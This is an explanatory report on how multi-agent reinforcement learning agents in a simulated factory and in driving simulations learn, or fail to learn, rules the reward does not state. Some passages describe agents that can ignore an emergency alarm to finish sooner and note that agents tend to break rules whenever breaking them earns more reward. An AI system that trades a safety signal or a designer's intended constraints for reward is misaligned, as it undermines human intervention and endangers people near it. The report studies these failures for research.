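# Non-functional requirements in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what agents learn from the task and what needs an explicit mechanism

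## What is a non-functional requirement when agents learn their own behaviour?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a method of training several agents, such as robots or pieces of software, in a shared environment. The agents receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more. In a factory that makes every item to order, for example, robots might carry items between machines, and their designers might reward them for finishing orders fast. The designers also expect the robots to avoid collisions, spare the machines needless wear and stop when an alarm sounds, but the reward doesn't measure any of these.

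In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) simulated a factory of this kind, with up to eight agents moving among twenty-five machines. A functional requirement is what the system must accomplish, which here is finishing all the ordered items. A non-functional requirement is a condition on how it does so, such as avoiding collisions or sharing the work evenly. The specification is the full set of both kinds of requirement. A programmer can write code that prevents collisions, but a designer who trains agents writes a reward, and the trained agents may or may not avoid collisions.

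In a review of manufacturing control, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) argues that MARL suits factories well. Each vehicle or machine senses only its own surroundings, the plant keeps changing, and a poor choice may cause congestion later in another part of the plant. Controllers must also now manage energy use and carbon emissions as well as throughput. MARL's suitability for these conditions does not, however, guarantee convergence or safety.

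### A disputed distinction

Software engineers had argued about the term "non-functional requirement" for decades before Ritz and colleagues took it up. Glinz's *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) compared thirteen entries from textbooks, standards, dissertations and the web. It found broad agreement that functional requirements describe a system's functions or behaviour, but no agreement about non-functional requirements. Authors disagreed about whether to include constraints, and some used the term only for properties of the whole system. Two IEEE standards did not define it.

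Rewording a requirement can also change it from non-functional to functional. Glinz gives the example of a requirement that a system prevent unauthorised access to customer data, which is non-functional under every definition he lists. If an engineer refines it to say that the database shall grant access only to users who have identified themselves by name and password, it describes a function, although its purpose is still security. The same can happen with a requirement to avoid collisions. "The robots shall operate safely" sounds like a quality, while "a robot shall not enter a cell that is already full" is a rule of behaviour that a tester can check move by move.

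His remedy is to ask why somebody stated the requirement, using four questions in a fixed order. A requirement is functional if its purpose was to specify behaviour, data or a reaction to an input. It is a performance requirement if its purpose was to restrict timing, speed or volume, and a quality requirement if its purpose was to specify a particular quality such as reliability. Any other restriction is a constraint. The last three kinds are non-functional, so he defines a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". He regards the popular rule that functional means "what" and non-functional means "how" as too coarse.

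The factory experiment supports Glinz's last point. Stopping at an alarm is a reaction to an input, so it is functional by his first question, but Ritz and colleagues list it among the non-functional constraints. Speed is a performance requirement by his second question, but the experiment includes it in the functional goal of completing items as fast as possible. The same paper's introduction gives saving time as an example of a non-functional requirement, so the paper treats speed as both functional and non-functional.

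Other authors count even more requirements as functional. *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* (2022), a project report that classifies requirements, puts safety properties and timing behaviour under the functional heading, which would make "no collisions" functional however it is worded. In *Are “Non-functional” Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) examined 530 requirements labelled as non-functional, or as a quality, in 11 industrial specifications from five companies. They found that 75% described what the system does, while the rest concerned its technical form, such as the programming language. Two of them classified the requirements together, after splitting some and discarding others as vague or out of scope. The exact share therefore depends on their judgement, but a somewhat stricter reading would probably still find that most of the requirements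 describe what the system does.

The current international quality model, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), numbered 25010, lists functional suitability as one of nine product characteristics instead of separating functional from non-functional requirements. This edition added safety as a characteristic, with "fail safe" and "operational constraint" among its parts. A factory requirement can still fall under two characteristics. A robot that takes needless detours falls short on functional appropriateness, which the standard illustrates with a product that leaves out unnecessary steps, and on resource utilisation, since the standard counts energy and materials as resources.

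In machine learning, the thing that training optimises may itself count as non-functional. De Martino and Palomba (2023), in *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 69 studies and extracted 30 non-functional requirements in six classes. Accuracy, the degree to which predictions match actual values, appeared most often, in 53 studies; fairness appeared in 19 and safety in seven. They include accuracy because earlier authors did, and because it fits a definition of non-functional requirements as criteria for judging a system's operation rather than specific behaviours. Glinz had found almost the same wording in a Wikipedia article and complained that it could mean nearly anything. None of the 30 names refers to a relation between agents, such as keeping out of each other's way, although such relations are much of what designers of robot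 teams worry about.

For trained agents, whether a requirement is labelled functional or non-functional matters less in practice than whether the reward, or anything else in the training, refers to it. The distinction between what a system does and how it does it is still convenient, provided that researchers state for each experiment how they classify borderline cases such as speed.

### Soft and hard constraints

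Glinz, in *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements*, separates whether a requirement is functional from whether it is hard or soft. He calls a requirement hard if it is either met or not met, and soft if it can be met to a degree. Non-functional requirements can be either, though people often assume that they are flexible and that functional ones are strict. Response time, for example, is a performance requirement that is usually soft in a user interface and can be hard in a real-time system.

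In this report, a soft constraint is a requirement whose violations should be few, and a hard constraint is one that the agents must not violate. Ritz and colleagues use the terms a little differently, based on incentives. Their soft constraints are rules that an agent gains nothing by breaking. The wrong machine leaves an item unaltered, and a robot that tries to enter a full cell stays where it is. Their hard constraint is the alarm, which the simulated robots can ignore to finish sooner. A rule can easily be strict even when agents gain nothing by breaking it, so strictness and incentives need to be considered separately.

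Requirements may also conflict. Harmon, DeLoach and Robby studied this in hand-designed agents in *Abstract Requirement Analysis in Multiagent System Design*. They measured efficiency by the expected number of attempts a plan needs, which is the sum of 1/(1 − p) over its steps, where p is the probability that a step fails. They measured unreliability by the sum of the p's. A plan of two steps that each fail one time in five needs 2.5 attempts on average, while a plan of three steps that never fail needs 3. The shorter plan is therefore more efficient but less reliable, with 0.4 expected failures against none. Because the design was explicit, software could enumerate every successful run, 2,592 of them in their example of a scientific conference, and show the conflicts before anybody built the system. Their rules were soft in that agents could suspend them, the least important first, but only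 when the system could not otherwise progress.

When agents learn their behaviour, designers have no such list of runs in advance. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners who build agents on large language models, a different technology with a similar difficulty. The practitioners discovered requirements by building an agent, observing what it did and revising what they asked for. Ritz and colleagues propose a related loop for MARL, in which a requirement that the reward function does not need might not belong in the specification. Removing such a requirement seems premature. Agents may respect a rule only because of the current factory layout, and a designer who has removed the rule from the specification has no reason to check it after the layout changes.

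### The learning problem

The standard mathematical description of several agents learning together is the Markov game. Ritz and colleagues write it with seven parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| D | the agents, numbered 1 to n | the robots |
| S | the possible states | where every robot is and what work each item still needs |
| A | the joint actions, one action per agent | each robot moves in one of four directions, queues at a machine or stays put |
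| P | the probability of each next state, given the state and joint action | how the floor changes after all the robots have acted |
| R | the reward | credit for finished work, less a small cost per step |
| Z | the local observations | what each robot can perceive |
| Ω | the rule that produces the observations | what the robots perceive next |

An agent's policy, πᵢ, gives the probability of each of its actions for each observation. The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy π. Each agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return:

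Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … ]

Here s is the current state, a is the joint action taken in it, rᵢ(k) is the reward agent i receives k steps later, and E is the average over possible outcomes when all agents then follow π. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 0.95, the value used in most of the factory experiments, a reward twenty steps away keeps about 36% of its weight.

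Only the reward enters this formula, so a collision affects an agent's return only if it reduces the reward directly or delays something that earns reward. All agents may share one team reward, or each may receive its own individual reward. With a team reward, the agents must work out whose action caused a gain or penalty, which is called the credit assignment problem.

A further difficulty comes from learning in company. Suppose one robot finds that the northern corridor is always free, because its neighbour goes south. The neighbour then discovers a better route through the north. The factory has not changed, yet what the first robot learned about the corridor is now wrong. In symbols, the chance that agent i reaches state s′ after its own action aᵢ is an average over what the others might do:

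Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | z₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i stands for all the other agents, and the sum runs over their possible actions. P stays fixed, but the other agents' policies change throughout training, so Pᵢ changes too and the problem becomes non-stationary. This especially affects requirements such as collision avoidance, because whether a move causes a collision depends on where the other robots go.

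### Independent learners and centralised training

The simplest approach, independent DQN, does not address this difficulty. Each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of every action available to the agent. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. The training algorithm compares the estimate for the chosen action with the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next step, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. This approach scales easily to more agents. However, it is not guaranteed to converge, because the other agents keep changing, and some of the stored experience used for training (up to 20,000 moves in the factory) reflects behaviour they have since abandoned.

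Centralised training with decentralised execution makes use of the fact that training usually happens in a simulator or laboratory. There the algorithm can see the whole state and everybody's actions. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) do this by addition. Each agent has its own value function, and the algorithm trains their sum to predict the team's return:

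Q(s, a) = Q₁(z₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(zₙ, aₙ)

QMIX replaces the sum with a second neural network that combines the individual values monotonically, meaning that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. When every agent picks its highest-valued action, the resulting joint action has the highest team value, so the agents need no central coordinator after training.

A small collision problem shows the drawback of this convenience. Two robots stand on either side of a free cell that has room for one. The team gains 1 if exactly one robot enters, 0 if both wait, and −1 if both try to enter. In VDN, the values of the two outcomes where one robot enters and the other waits must have the same sum as the values of "both enter" and "both wait", because both sums contain the same four individual terms. The true sums are 2 and −1. QMIX cannot fit these values either. Each robot should enter when the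 other waits and wait when the other enters, but a monotonic mixture cannot reverse an agent's ranking of its own actions in response to the other's choice. The robots may still behave correctly if training leads one to prefer entering and the other to prefer waiting. They then pick a good joint action, although the estimates for the remaining combinations are wrong.

In the factory experiments, Ritz and colleagues trained independent DQN agents on individual rewards, but trained VDN and QMIX on a global reward. Differences between the three methods' results therefore reflect the reward signal as well as the learning method.

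### A test for implicit learning

In implicit learning, agents learn to meet a requirement that no reward term, constraint or restriction refers to. An explicit mechanism is anything added to training or execution because of that requirement, such as a penalty, a limit on a measured cost, a filter on actions or an imposed division of roles. Researchers can tell the two apart by experiment.

1. Train the agents on the task reward alone, several times from different random starting points.
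2. Count violations with a counter in the simulator that has no influence on the reward, and record task performance.
3. Add the mechanism, then train again with the same algorithm, the same environment and the same number of episodes.
4. Count again, and compare violations, task performance and the training time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Ritz and colleagues used a similar design. They trained ten networks per condition, each for 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, and summed violations over all agents and steps. They measured performance by the step at which the last agent finished. Agents trained on task reward alone still committed violations. Adding penalty terms reduced these violations, but in some settings the agents took longer to finish.

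A low count in the first run suggests implicit learning only if the agents had chances to break the rule. Two robots on a large floor may never meet, and even untrained agents would then score well, so the researcher needs a count for untrained agents too. The first reward must also leave out the requirement being tested. The factory's basic reward already includes a small penalty per step, which makes it a fair baseline for collisions but a poor one for wasted time. The test works for both functional and non-functional requirements, because it depends only on what the first reward left out.

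The result also holds only for a particular task and amount of training. A requirement is subsumed if all near-optimal policies for the task meet it, undetermined if only some do, and conflicting if none do. Agents can fail to meet even a subsumed requirement if training stops early. When a requirement is undetermined, the number of collisions may vary widely between training runs, so an average over ten networks can hide a few whose agents collide constantly.

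A low violation count in testing is not enough to show that a team meets a hard constraint. If a trained team never ignores the alarm in 1,000 independent test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about 3 episodes in 1,000. Violations during training also matter when the robots learn on a real factory floor, because a collision damages machines whether it happens early or late in training.

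## What did the smart factory experiment find?

Ritz and colleagues, a group at LMU Munich and Siemens, added a penalty to the reward for breaking each of the factory's rules. How much this slowed the agents' work depended on the rule. Agents learned to stay on the paths without losing any speed, but a penalty for using the wrong machine made them take longer to finish their tasks. In a factory with an alarm, agents that faced every penalty from the start obeyed the alarm but did not finish in time. Agents that faced some of the penalties only from about halfway through training obeyed the alarm and finished in time.

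### The factory floor

The simulated factory is a 5 × 5 grid of machines of different types. Each agent carries one item from an entry on the left to an exit on the right, and the item needs work at several machines on the way. The item's tasks are grouped into buckets. The agent can do the tasks within a bucket in any order but must finish one bucket before starting the next. In the experiments, every item had two buckets of two random tasks each. For example, an agent with the list [{5, 6}, {1, 3}] first visits a machine of type 5 and one of type 6, in whichever order is quicker, and then does the same for types 1 and 3.

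Each machine processes one item per time step, and an agent waiting in a queue can do nothing else. To keep the task solvable for eight agents, Ritz and colleagues spread machines of each type across the grid, whereas real factories often group them by type.

Agents can move only between neighbouring cells connected by a path, and most cells can hold only one agent. Four cells with connections on all sides can each hold half the team, and agents can pass each other only there. The entry and the exit can each hold the whole team. The group tried several layouts and reported the results for the hardest one.

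The design builds on an earlier factory from *Leveraging Statistical Multi-Agent Online Planning with Emergent Value Function Approximation* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2018). Agents there had the same six actions and shared one reward, the change in a score from one step to the next. The score was the number of completed items minus the remaining tasks, the costs and a time penalty that grew by 0.1 per step for every unfinished item. The later factory also rewards agents by the change in a score, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. It adds a separate count for each kind of rule violation, so the designers can weight each rule separately.

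### What an agent gains by breaking a rule

An agent gains nothing by breaking three of the factory's four rules, which Ritz and colleagues call soft constraints. These rules require agents to use only the machine type that the task needs, stay on the paths, and avoid colliding with other agents.

The simulator blocks every forbidden move, so robots never touch. A "collision" in this experiment is an attempt to enter a full cell. A real factory would need another mechanism to block these moves, and the collision counts measure how often trained agents would rely on it.

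The fourth rule, the hard constraint, is that agents must freeze while the emergency signal is on. The simulator doesn't enforce this rule, and it is the only one that agents can benefit from breaking.

### The reward schemes

The designers first define a potential Φ, which is a running total of everything they want to count:

Φ = α·(items completed) + β·(tasks finished) − δ·(steps) − ζ·(machines used) − η·(path violations) − θ·(collisions) − ι·(emergency violations)

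The reward for a step is the potential after the step minus the potential before it. If an agent finishes a task, the potential rises by β and falls by δ, so the agent receives β − δ. This form comes from potential-based reward shaping, which adds such differences to an existing task reward. The method's guarantees probably do not carry over to a reward that consists only of these differences.

Ritz and colleagues compared seven sets of weights. An empty cell means that the scheme leaves the term out.

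| Term | r0 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | rx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item completed (α) | +5.0 | | | | | | |
| Task finished (β) | | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Step (δ) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Machine use (ζ) | | | −0.2 | | | −0.2 | 0 to −0.2 |
| Path violation (η) | | | | −0.1 | | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Collision (θ) | | | | | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 to −0.4 |
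| Emergency violation (ι) | | | | | | −1.0 | 0 to −1.0 |

Scheme r0 translates "complete the items as fast as possible" most directly. It gives a reward only when all four tasks are done, and an untrained agent seldom finishes them all within 50 steps. Scheme r1 rewards each task separately, so agents receive useful feedback much earlier. Neither scheme refers to any of the four rules, so r1 is the baseline for what agents learn from the task alone.

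The weights determine how large the penalty for breaking a rule is relative to the penalty for taking longer. Under r5, a collision is penalized as much as four extra steps, and ignoring the alarm once is penalized as much as ten. Suppose an agent wants to enter a full cell. Waiting reduces its reward by 0.1, a detour of two extra steps by 0.2, and pushing ahead by 0.5, because the agent is penalized for both the step and the collision. Under r1, pushing ahead reduces its reward by 0.1, the same as waiting.

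It is unclear whether the machine term penalizes every machine use or only wrong ones. The formula multiplies the term's weight by the number of machines used, which would include correct uses, but the group describes the results as the effect of punishing *wrong* enqueueing. If every use counts, the penalty also reduces the reward for correct uses, so an agent earns 0.8 instead of 1.0 for a finished task at the standard weight of 0.2.

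### Adding penalties during training

Scheme rx draws on curriculum learning, in which a learner starts with an easier version of a problem. Agents begin with the task reward, the step cost and the path penalty. The machine, collision and emergency penalties start at zero, and the designers raise them once the agents have learned the basic task. With eight agents, the designers changed the weights at episodes 2,000 and 3,000. In the alarm experiment, they changed them once, at around episode 2,500.

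By that point an agent mostly repeats the actions it already rates highest, and it might never try a different route that avoids the new penalty. Ritz and colleagues therefore reset the exploration rate to 0.25 after each change, so the agent again chose a random action about a quarter of the time. They also reset the optimiser's momentum, the part of each network update that carries over from earlier updates.

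The designers mention no reset of the stored experience. The store holds up to 20,000 moves, or at least 400 episodes' worth for one agent, and the rewards in it come from the old weights. If they did not clear or recalculate it, the agents continued to learn partly from the old reward for hundreds of episodes after each change.

### The four experiments

| Experiment | Agents | Learning methods | Reward schemes |
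|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | 4 | DQN | r0 to r5 |
| Larger team | 8 | DQN, VDN, QMIX | r1, r5 |
| Staged penalties | 8 | DQN, VDN, QMIX | r1, r5, rx |
| Alarm | 6 | DQN | r5, rx |

All four used the training length and the ten networks per condition described earlier. Performance is the step at which the last agent finishes, so one slow agent is enough to worsen a team's result.

### Paths, machines and collisions

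The experiment with four agents tested the three soft constraints one at a time. In the published version, Ritz and colleagues plot four sizes of each penalty, which appear from the labels to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The agents make at most 200 moves in an episode. The axes of the graphs run to 70 path violations, 35 wrong enqueueings and 20 collisions per episode, which gives a rough upper limit for the averages during training.

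**Path violations** were the easiest to deal with. A small penalty was enough to minimise them, and none of the penalties affected performance. This is plausible because the paths never move, so an agent can learn where they are without considering other agents.

**Wrong machine use** also fell to a minimum with a small penalty, but the agents needed more steps to finish all the tasks, and larger penalties slowed them further. It is unclear from the paper whether the penalty applied to every machine use or only to mistakes. If it applied to every use, the largest penalty would have left an agent with only 0.2 for a correctly finished task, which could explain the slowdown. If it applied only to mistakes, perhaps agents hesitated to queue for any machine while they were unsure which was right.

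**Collisions** took larger penalties to minimise, and only the large penalties made the agents slower to converge on good behaviour. A designer would probably mind this less than the effect of the machine penalty, because slower convergence adds hours of simulation, whereas a team that needs more steps to finish is slower on every order it handles.

Scheme r5, which combines all the penalties, clearly reduced the total number of violations, and four agents needed no more steps with it than with r1. This is a little surprising given the result for machine use, because r5 includes the machine penalty at 0.2. The slowdown at that weight may have been small, or the other penalties may have made up for it by keeping agents out of each other's way. Agents with the sparse scheme r0 never converged.

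### Eight agents

With eight agents in the same space, r5 still reduced violations for all three learning methods, but all three now took more steps than with r1. Ritz and colleagues suggest that the agents were in effect competing for machines and stretches of path.

VDN agents committed fewer violations than independent DQN agents under r1 but more under r5. This is likely because the DQN agents earned individual rewards and the VDN agents a shared one. A DQN agent that causes a collision receives the penalty itself and can link it to its action, whereas in a VDN team the penalty goes into a shared total and training has to identify which agent was responsible. Without penalties, a shared reward may even help, because an agent that holds up its neighbours also reduces its own reward. The experiment cannot confirm either part of this explanation, because no team used VDN with individual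 rewards or DQN with a shared one.

QMIX agents committed the most violations under both schemes, but this may not be a weakness of QMIX in general. The group gave VDN and QMIX the same settings as DQN, and QMIX might have done better with its own settings because it has an additional network to train.

Staged penalties helped the DQN agents most. Violations and steps jumped briefly at episodes 2,000 and 3,000, when the weights changed, and then fell again.

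| Method | Violations with rx at the end of training | Steps needed with rx |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | nearly as few as with r5 | close to r1 and well below r5 |
| VDN | nearly as few as with r5 | more than r1, only slightly fewer than r5 |
| QMIX | nearly as few as with r5, but reached later | between r1 and r5 |

The DQN agents complied much better and were almost as fast. With VDN, changing the weights disrupted learning, and the agents did barely better than when all the penalties applied from the start. Ritz and colleagues conclude that the timing and size of each added term matter a great deal, and that a schedule that suits one method may not suit another.

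It is less certain that the staging itself produced the improvement. Agents trained with rx also had two additional periods of exploration, which agents trained with r5 did not. Ordinary exploration faded over roughly 1,000 steps, which is only a few dozen episodes if these steps are moves in the factory. A fair comparison would include a group trained with r5 whose exploration rate also returned to 0.25 at episodes 2,000 and 3,000. Without that group, the later penalties and the renewed exploration are both possible causes, so copying only the schedule of weights might not reproduce the improvement.

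### The alarm

The alarm experiment, with six DQN agents, is the only one in which the agents could finish faster by breaking a rule. For this experiment, Ritz and colleagues used a discount factor of 1.0 instead of 0.95 and moved agents to a final state with zero potential after each episode, to meet the conditions of shaping theory. The results for the two schemes in this experiment can be compared with each other, but not directly with the results for four and eight agents.

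With r5, agents stopped violating the alarm and kept soft violations to a minimum, but they failed to finish their tasks within the 50 steps. With rx, they finished in an adequate time and kept both kinds of violation to a minimum once the missing penalties took effect at around episode 2,500.

The r5 agents had a strong incentive to obey the alarm, since the penalty for ignoring it was 1.0 per step and the penalty for standing still was 0.1. They learned to obey it but failed at their task, which the researchers explain by saying that some penalties hamper exploration if they are present from the beginning. The experiment does not identify which penalty was responsible, because rx delays the machine, collision and emergency penalties together. Delaying only the emergency penalty would have shown whether it caused the failure or whether the six agents were struggling with three penalties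 at once.

The experiment also had no run with r1, so it cannot show how often agents ignore an alarm when nothing in the reward refers to it. The first half of the rx training comes close, because the emergency penalty was still zero then.

This first half is a serious drawback for a hard constraint, because the agents spent some 2,500 episodes with no incentive to stop for an alarm. That is acceptable in a simulator but not among people and real machines. The group also describes the violations under rx as minimised, which is weaker than eliminated, and doesn't report how often the alarm sounded or for how long. The experiment shows that agents can learn to respect an alarm and still finish their work, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will.

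### Did agents learn the soft constraints from the task alone?

Ritz and colleagues write in their introduction that some non-functional requirements are "(partially) subsumed" by functional ones, by which they mean that agents learn them easily. They reason that a blocked move or a visit to the wrong machine brings an agent no closer to finishing, so an agent learning to finish fast should also learn to avoid such actions without a separate mechanism.

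The results for r1 do not support this. Agents that earned reward only for the task performed well in every experiment that included them, but they did not eliminate the violations in the training time available. In their conclusion, the researchers say that such agents have a high tendency to violate the non-functional requirements.

The two statements can be reconciled if one describes the best possible agents and the other describes what real agents learn in 5,000 episodes. Under r1, a wasted step reduces the reward by 0.1, while a finished task adds 1.0. Once an agent has learned to collect the large rewards, it has only a weak signal for removing small errors. A path penalty of 0.1 doubles the penalty for a blocked move, which was enough to remove these errors. On this view, the task does imply the rules, and agents would eventually learn them with more training, so the path penalty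 only speeds up learning.

Agents may gain nothing from violations, but in some cases they also lose nothing. An agent waiting for a busy cell can stay put, or it can try to enter and be turned away. Both take one step and leave it in the same place, so r1 rewards them equally. Trying might even be better if the agent ahead moves on at that moment and the simulator then lets the follower in. Similarly, an agent that has finished its last task while others are still working can push against a missing path until the episode ends without losing any reward, unless the simulator stops counting its moves.

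In these situations, some of the fastest teams keep the rules and others do not, so the task leaves the rules undetermined rather than subsuming them. More training would not remove such violations. This could partly explain why collisions needed larger penalties than path violations, since agents have to wait where cells are crowded. A longer run with r1 would help to decide between the explanations, especially if the researchers counted violations separately for agents that were waiting, had finished, or had a more useful action available.

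Small penalties are enough to teach agents the path and machine rules, and the path penalty doesn't reduce speed. But every soft constraint needed some penalty, so "subsumed" overstates the result. The experiment therefore gives little support to the group's own suggestion that requirements which can be left out of the reward may not belong in the specification.

### Limits of the experiment

All the results come from one layout of one simulated factory. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the largest team had eight agents. Ritz and colleagues give most results as curves with 95% confidence intervals and do not state the values, so a reader can tell that r5 reduced violations but not by what percentage. They also do not describe in detail what each agent could perceive. This matters a lot for collisions, because an agent that can't see its neighbours can hardly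 avoid them, whatever the penalty.

The researchers set the weights and the schedule by hand. Anyone with a different factory would have to find new values by trial and error, and VDN's trouble with the staged scheme suggests that this might take a while. The researchers propose an automatic curriculum as the next step, which would adjust the reward to the agents' progress.

The experiment compares rewards only with one another, so it can't show whether penalties work better than a fixed limit on the number of violations or an action filter that agents could take into account while learning. The group argues that blocking individual actions would not be enough, since agents that all want to leave by the same exit could avoid collisions and still remain stuck. The factory illustrates this to some extent, because it blocks forbidden moves and the agents still have to learn to coordinate.

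The experiment did not test several requirements that designers care about. Each agent carried one item with four tasks, so the division of work was fixed in advance and the agents could not learn to share it fairly or unfairly. Waiting time could have been uneven, but the researchers did not measure it. They list robustness to unexpected events and human intervention among the typical requirements of a factory, but of these they tested only the alarm. They never closed a path, broke a machine or replaced a team member after training.

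### Later work

The group published a revised version, *Specification Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in 2022. It has 19 pages instead of ten, but its abstract describes the same factory, the same maximum of eight agents and the same three learning methods, and mentions no other environment. The abstract also gives essentially the same conclusion, that agents can learn to satisfy a given set of requirements if the reward includes them. A revision by the same team is not a replication, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

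The research continued mainly in Munich. Ritz's archived university page, *Dr. Fabian Ritz*, lists theses he supervised on communication between agents in the smart factory (2020), potential-based reward shaping (2022) and a specification-aware search for errors in trained agents (2024). In *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (2022), Ritz, Phan and colleagues drew on the work with Siemens to describe how companies might develop learning systems. They treat a claim that a system meets a requirement as a test result for a particular model, trained with particular settings on particular data. By the same reasoning, a low collision count in the factory is a result for the layout and number of agents tested, and developers need to test again when either changes.

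The closest follow-up is by Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, with Ritz among the authors. They ask how a team can break a specification although each agent does what its own reward asks. If F stands for "meets the specification", they look for cases in which

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

The left side is true if the team's joint policy passes. The right side is true only if every agent passes when judged alone. If each robot drives well but two of them block a doorway, the right side is true and the left side is false.

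The experiment used two small grid worlds with two agents each. An agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target, and it could perceive only its own position and the nearest target. In one world, the agents had to collect coins together, and one of them started at equal distances from two coins, so its choice was more or less random. In the other, both agents had to pass through the same bottleneck in opposite directions. The researchers trained the agents separately and then put them together, as might happen when a factory buys robots from different suppliers.

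In both worlds, performance dropped markedly and the agents failed in ways that could be dangerous in a real system. Agents that planned their routes from a complete map instead of learning, and also ignored the other agent, had the same problems. More training would not have helped these planners, because the fault lay in the rewards and observations the designers had given each agent. Altmann and colleagues recommend changing these when a team misbehaves. A similar control in the smart factory, with agents that plan optimally for r1, would show which of the remaining violations come from unfinished learning and which the task reward allows.

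## Which requirements do agents learn from the task reward alone?

Agents rewarded only for a task tend to learn the requirements that help them do it well. Simulated cars, for example, learn to keep to lanes when traffic is heavy enough for lanes to prevent crashes. Agents don't reliably learn a requirement if they can do the task equally well without it, and they may well learn to violate it if that earns them more reward.

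### Three classes of requirement

As defined earlier, a requirement is subsumed, undetermined or conflicting if all, some or none of the near-optimal policies meet it. To make "near-optimal" precise, let J(π) be the average task reward that a team earns with the joint policy π, and let J\* be the highest average that any joint policy can earn. The near-optimal policies are those that come within a small margin ε of the best:

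J(π) ≥ J\* − ε

Suppose two robots carry items in opposite directions between two halls. They can use a west aisle, which takes 8 steps and is wide enough for them to pass each other, or an east aisle, which takes 10. They earn 1 for each delivery and lose 0.1 for each step, so they do best by always taking the west aisle, which earns them an average of 0.2 per delivery. The table uses a margin of 0.01 and assumes that an alarm sounds once on every trip.

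| Requirement | Effect on average reward per delivery | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Use the east aisle on fewer than one trip in ten | Breaking the rule costs at least 0.02 | Subsumed |
| Keep to the right in the west aisle | None, since both robots could equally well keep left | Undetermined |
| Stand still for three steps when the alarm sounds | Obeying the rule costs 0.3 | Conflicting |

Nobody can check every policy, but two numbers are enough to classify a requirement: the highest average reward among policies that meet it and the highest among policies that break it. If the best policy that breaks the requirement falls short of J\* by more than ε, the requirement is subsumed. If the best policy that meets it falls short by more than ε, the requirement is conflicting. Otherwise, it is undetermined.

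Researchers could estimate how well agents can do a task while breaking a rule by giving them a small bonus for each violation in simulation. If the agents then break the rule often and do the task as well as before, the task leaves the rule undetermined. If their task performance drops, the rule is probably subsumed by the task, although training may have missed a way to break it without doing worse.

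The margin should reflect how precisely training can optimise. If ten training runs with the same reward end up 0.05 apart, a margin of 0.01 would exclude most of the trained teams. A larger margin includes more policies, so a requirement that was subsumed or conflicting can become undetermined.

A rule that agents must never break can almost never be subsumed in this sense. A robot that takes the east aisle once in a thousand trips loses only 0.0002 per delivery on average. If a single violation reduces the reward by a limited amount, agents can break the rule at some low frequency and stay within the margin, however small it is. The task reward can therefore make violations rare, but designers can't rely on it to rule them out.

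Rare events cause a similar difficulty. If the alarm sounds on only one trip in a hundred, stopping for it lowers the average reward per delivery by 0.003. The alarm rule may be the most important one in the factory, but it becomes undetermined because teams that obey it earn almost the same reward as teams that don't.

### Why agents may fail to learn a subsumed requirement

Even when a requirement is subsumed, agents learn it only if they can detect the cost of breaking it. Suppose a learner compares two behaviours by their total reward per episode, and chance makes this total vary with a standard deviation of σ. For a difference of d to be twice its standard error, the learner needs about

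n = 8σ²/d²

episodes of each behaviour. With σ = 1, a difference of 0.5 takes 32 episodes and a difference of 0.1 takes 800. Real algorithms also learn from individual steps and need fewer episodes, but small costs still take much longer to learn than large ones. This is one possible reason for the violations that remained in the smart factory.

Agents must also be able to observe whatever the requirement depends on. A robot that can't see round a corner can't learn to give way only when another robot is coming. It can slow down at every corner or accept an occasional collision, and it will tend towards whichever loses less reward.

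Finally, training must last long enough and include the relevant situations. Two robots that never meet in training get no chance to learn to give way, however many episodes they complete.

### Road rules

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without crashing. A car received a reward of 1 for arriving. If it hit another car or left the road, it received a penalty of 1 and its drive ended. Both cars in a collision were penalized, regardless of fault. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky movements and slow progress.

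The reward had no term for lanes, traffic lights or right of way, but collision avoidance had an explicit mechanism. The experiment tested whether agents trained to avoid collisions also learn the conventions that help them do so.

Each car had a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres. The researchers made the scanner less reliable by deleting a random share of its readings at every step. In some experiments a car followed a fixed track and controlled only its speed, while in the experiments on lanes it also chose its path.

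The cars learned to use traffic lights and keep to lanes. On a junction copied from a real one, they kept a safe following distance about 98.45% of the time and gave way to cars that had arrived earlier about 85% of the time. On a one-way highway, faster and slower cars separated into different lanes. When each car could send a one-bit signal to the car behind, the signal came to reflect the sender's heading, especially when the cars' scanners were poor.

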